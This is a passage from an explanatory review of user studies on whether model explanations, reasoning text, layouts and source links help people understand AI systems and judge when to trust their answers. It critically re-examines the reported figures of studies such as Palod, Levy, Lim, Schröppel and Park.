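No single explanation could answer all of the researchers' questions. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when it did not contain the answer, they usually didn't notice and made up a rule to get one. One participant saw that three factors had lowered the score and concluded that their values must be too low. All nine used the shapes of one applicant's curves to judge which factor had mattered most to that applicant's current score, and all assumed that the same curves would apply to other applicants.

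Neither seeing the three explanations together nor using a chatbot that supplied the missing explanation reliably corrected these mistakes. Some participants treated the extra information as confirmation of what they already believed.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. They could answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten questions. People who had seen only the contributions got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, but recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People who saw curves recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable ones.

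Other participants first practised with a chatbot that told them when a question went beyond the explanation, said why, and showed them a different explanation that could answer it. In the test, without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about contributions and 60.6% of those about curves. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not just become more willing to say "cannot tell".

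A simulation test could miss this kind of misunderstanding. Suppose paying more bills on time raises everyone's score. Someone who wrongly thinks Alex's curve proves this will still predict the next applicant's score correctly. The mistake will show only if the test includes a factor whose effect differs from person to person.

### Harder tasks

Some researchers have tried to make shortcuts less useful by having people control the model. In Ross and colleagues' main task, participants saw a target line next to one produced by the model. They turned dials to adjust the model's line, watching it change, until it matched the target closely enough.

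This task distinguished the models much better. The table shows the share of targets that people matched within the time allowed, with 15 participants for each type of material.

| | Clear dials | Autoencoder's mixed dials |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy lines | 83% | 34% |
| Simple shapes | 75% | 15% |

Ross and colleagues also tested models that generate handwritten digits. People matched 73% of the targets with a model that had a separate control for choosing the digit, and 38% with an autoencoder. In interviews, participants independently gave many of the first model's dials similar names, such as "rotation" and "thickness", but could hardly name any of the autoencoder's. These shared names are better evidence of understanding than the completion rate, because people could also match a target by trial and error. Some moved each dial until the percentage of agreement on the screen stopped rising.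 One participant found this so easy that they could have held a conversation at the same time.

It is unlikely that people did better with the clear models only because those models were easier to search by trial and error. Ross and colleagues noted that the clear models did not always have fewer possible outputs to search. People also improved most consistently with the clear models. Still, dials that each control one property are easier to adjust one at a time, even for someone who has no idea what they do.

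Arora and colleagues' editing task with hotel reviews tests similar knowledge. Workers who had studied the list of influential words reversed more of BERT's classifications than workers who had never seen an explanation. They also reduced its confidence by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for the other group. Both groups saw BERT's confidence change as they edited, so the first group must have learned something useful from the list beyond what trial and error taught them.

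But Arora and colleagues also found that people can do well with an explanation in front of them and retain little of it. Workers who could see the coefficients of a linear model reversed 37% of its classifications, compared with 8% for workers who couldn't. After the coefficients were removed, the rates were 16% for the first group and 15% for the second. A test that leaves the explanation on the screen may mostly measure how well people can read it.

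Both tasks measure whether people can operate a model, which is only one kind of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, and suggests that people easily confuse the two. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may only want to know how to connect a phone to it.

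A worker who can make BERT classify a fake review as genuine may not know why BERT relies on certain words, or which reviews it misclassifies because of them. Arora and colleagues did not ask workers to identify BERT's mistakes. Ross and colleagues' task had no such mistakes to identify, because a generated line is not a claim that can be true or false.

Knowing why a model makes mistakes matters most for trust. A doctor could learn to lower the pneumonia model's risk score by adding asthma to a patient's record. She would score very well on an editing test, but she would also need to know why the asthma patients in the data had done so well to see that the lower score was dangerous.

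## Does reading a language model's reasoning help people judge when to trust it?

The easiest way for the doctor to learn why a model makes mistakes would be to read its reasons. Many language models appear to give reasons, because they write reasoning text before they answer. This text resembles a person's working notes, with plans, calculations, second thoughts and corrections.

Reasoning text is harder to assess than a list of coefficients. A language model chooses each word partly based on the words it has already written, so the text is part of the computation, but it doesn't necessarily describe that computation. Something the model never mentions can affect its answer, and some of the sentences it writes may have no effect. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reasoning text can misrepresent what determined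 an answer. Users also often don't see the original text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

People can read a language model's reasoning as an argument for its answer and check each step, whether or not the model really reached the answer that way. They can also read it as a record of how the model reached the answer, which they need if they want to know whether the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as an applicant's race. Checking the steps isn't enough for that, because they can all be sound even if the model reached its answer another way.

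### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people read the text as a record. They deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning, left the others in place, and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of it:

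sentence c influences sentence t if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here M is the model, q is the question, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose its most likely next word, so chance could not cause the difference. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases of change or no change.

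Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had produced in solving 15 school maths problems. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they also saw how the changed target sentence would begin.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who took longer. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% for Qwen3's, but with only about 25 questions per model, that gap may depend on which questions the test included.

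Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning text. Their published examples suggest a narrower conclusion, because deleting a sentence often changed only the wording or order of the reasoning. In one problem, the model had worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, and its next sentence was "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see", the model went straight to stating the total, so those words were the correct choice. Most participants instead chose a sentence that calculated the price of a discounted glass, a sensible choice for anyone asking where the $64 came from.

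In another example, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" became a sentence beginning "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". The test counts this as a change, although 16 divided by 4 is the same as 25% of 16.

The test can also miss facts that the model needs. In one problem, the model multiplied Seattle's number of sheep by four in the target sentence, and most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the question and a later sentence contained the same fact.

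The researchers never had the models finish their reasoning after a deletion, so nobody knows whether any deletion would have changed an answer. Levy and colleagues call recognising these dependencies a necessary condition for understanding the model's process. But a reader can check the argument without recognising them, for example by confirming that the glasses cost $64 without knowing what made the model stop and write "Wait".

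The experiment gives good reason not to judge a sentence's influence by how important it looks. Suppose a model's reasoning about a loan mentions the applicant's age. To find out whether that sentence affected the decision, a lender would have to delete it and let the model continue to a decision. This still wouldn't show whether age mattered, because the model could still use the age given in the application.

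### Does reasoning text help people recognise wrong answers?

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps people decide which answers to accept, which is the practical question for most users. They used maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and could therefore follow some of an explanation, but would struggle to solve the problems.

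Five groups of 25 people judged whether answers from DeepSeek-R1 were correct. Each person saw eight problems, half of them with wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments.

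| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning text | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The second column is calculated from the first and third. The paper's own tables differ from one another by a point or so.

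Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. If it had just made people more willing to accept any answer, both rates should have risen substantially. People made the same share of correct judgements with reasoning text as with arguments for and against. Their sensitivity, measured by d′ from signal-detection theory, was also about the same, at 0.58 and 0.54 respectively, compared with 0.19 with no explanation.

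Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest when people saw no explanation. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people without an explanation would accept 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so about 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. With reasoning text, they would accept 76 and 55, which lowers the share to 42% because they would accept many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure without an explanation to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

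The results don't establish that reasoning text informs people. The researchers compared every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against, and never tested reasoning text against no explanation. By a rough calculation, people who saw reasoning text judged correctly 7 percentage points more often than those who saw no explanation, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +17.

The advantage of arguments on both sides over no explanation is just as uncertain when calculated this way. It is significant (p = 0.032) in a model that allows for differences between people and between problems, but this was one of 15 comparisons and would not be significant after correcting for all of them. Reasoning text and arguments on both sides did not differ detectably in correct judgements (p = 0.933) or in how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.139). The best evidence of harm is that the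 one-sided argument raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer to 1.7 times those with both sides (p = 0.017), but this would not be significant after the same correction either.

If the differences are real, people shown reasoning text would reject 24 of 100 right answers and accept 55 of 100 wrong ones, while people shown arguments on both sides would reject 32 and accept 47. Both groups would make 79 mistakes in total, so arguments on both sides are better only if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

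Arguments against an answer may also make people more cautious without identifying a real error. In the published example, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error, but none that the model had made.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 56.5% of cases, participants said the reasoning text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, the lowest figure for any explanation. The highest, 83%, was for the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards. People accepted 87% of answers when they called the reasoning text helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they called it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Confusing reasoning may therefore be a useful warning sign. But participants rated the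 text after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

The model's high error rate also limits what the results show about ordinary use. If a model were right nine times out of ten and people judged its answers as they did here, those shown its reasoning would judge correctly about 73% of the time, while someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. People would probably accept more answers as they learned that the model was usually right, but this experiment could not show how many more.

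### Does a clearer layout help?

If the problem is that reasoning text is hard to follow, a better layout might solve it. Lim and colleagues compared six formats in September 2026, with 50 participants recruited from university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and the researchers inserted a single error into some solutions. Participants had to say whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where.

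| Format | Chosen as best overall | Errors located | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Reasoning behind the most common of five answers | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

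Plain reasoning did best on both measures, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did much worse. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests, and the percentages imply that most figures are based on only 20 to 26 answers. The difference in errors located, apparently 21 of 22 for plain reasoning and 12 of 21 for the plan format, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms, 2 of 26 against 5 of 26, could easily be.

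Lim and colleagues stress that people's preferences did not match their performance, but only two more people preferred the plan than preferred plain reasoning. Participants also rated the series of smaller questions best for locating errors, and they did locate 90.5% of the errors in it.

The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and each error was a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted something the reader could see. A score of 95.5% is probably close to the best people can do on such short texts.

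*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, August 2026) redesigned the reasoning text more thoroughly. The model stated the goal, premises and result of each step, so a person could check one step without remembering the rest. Readers could click on a step to see what it depended on. They could also correct a step and have the model redo the later ones. In the experiment, 80 people saw either this format or standard reasoning text and checked four solutions to school maths problems. Two of the solutions were wrong.

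People found the new format easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43), but they were no better at judging the solutions. They classified 62% correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw standard text. The difference was not significant, and the published standard errors are consistent with a gain from the new format of at most about 5 percentage points. Stated trust was just above 6 out of 7 in both groups, although half of the original solutions were wrong.

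The new text was about three times as long as the standard text because each step had to repeat its context. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of a clearer structure. Consistent with this, only 13 of the 37 people who read the new text recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 who read the standard text.

### Which mistakes do readers notice?

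Reading a model's reasoning helps most when the text is short, the reader is looking for mistakes, and the mistake conflicts with something the reader can see or already knows. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about which kinds of mistake readers catch. In the study, 800 people each saw a picture and description of one situation, with an AI's verdict on whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. They then said whether the AI's reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning sound and added a flaw to the rest.

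| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Stated trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues also examined unedited reasoning from six models and found that missing steps, which readers seem to be worst at catching, were the most common flaw.

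In Park and colleagues' study, trust in the AI was closely correlated with agreement with its verdict (r = 0.82). They argue that people judge the AI by this agreement, whatever the quality of its reasoning, but trust was also about a point lower when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, and had no detectable effect on trust. The 40% estimate includes people who saw sound reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

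All 800 people had to answer a direct question about errors before rating their trust. Chatbot users get no such prompt and may not read the reasoning.

Real reasoning text is also much longer than the texts in most of these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users what made such text hard to check. The users complained of length, repetition, and corrections that made it difficult to see which earlier statements a conclusion still depended on. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to find a baseball statistic from 1977. It first gave figures with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then repeated them as facts without checking them, so a reader who skipped the first mention would not know they were uncertain.

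One tool flags suspicious sentences in a language model's reasoning and shows how they affect later ones. In a test on 13 reasoning texts with 2,030 sentences, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, so users still have to sort the real errors from the false alarms. Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. There was no comparison group, so their ratings don't show that they caught more errors than they would have by reading the text without the tool.

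People can also check an answer against something outside the text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions. Participants could see a language model's answer, which was sometimes wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The explanations gave supporting details rather than an account of how the model had reached the answer.

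Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less on wrong ones. Both made people more confident in their own final answers. A link to a source lets the reader check a claim without trusting the model's argument for it, much as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments. The link helps only if the reader opens it and the source is accurate and relevant. Kim and colleagues found that the models sometimes supplied flawed sources.

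People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding, and with the earlier experiment in which people were better at judging a system's answers after seeing its answers to the parts of each question. But only three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The contradictions arose naturally, so those three explanations may have differed from the other nine in other ways that also made people suspicious.
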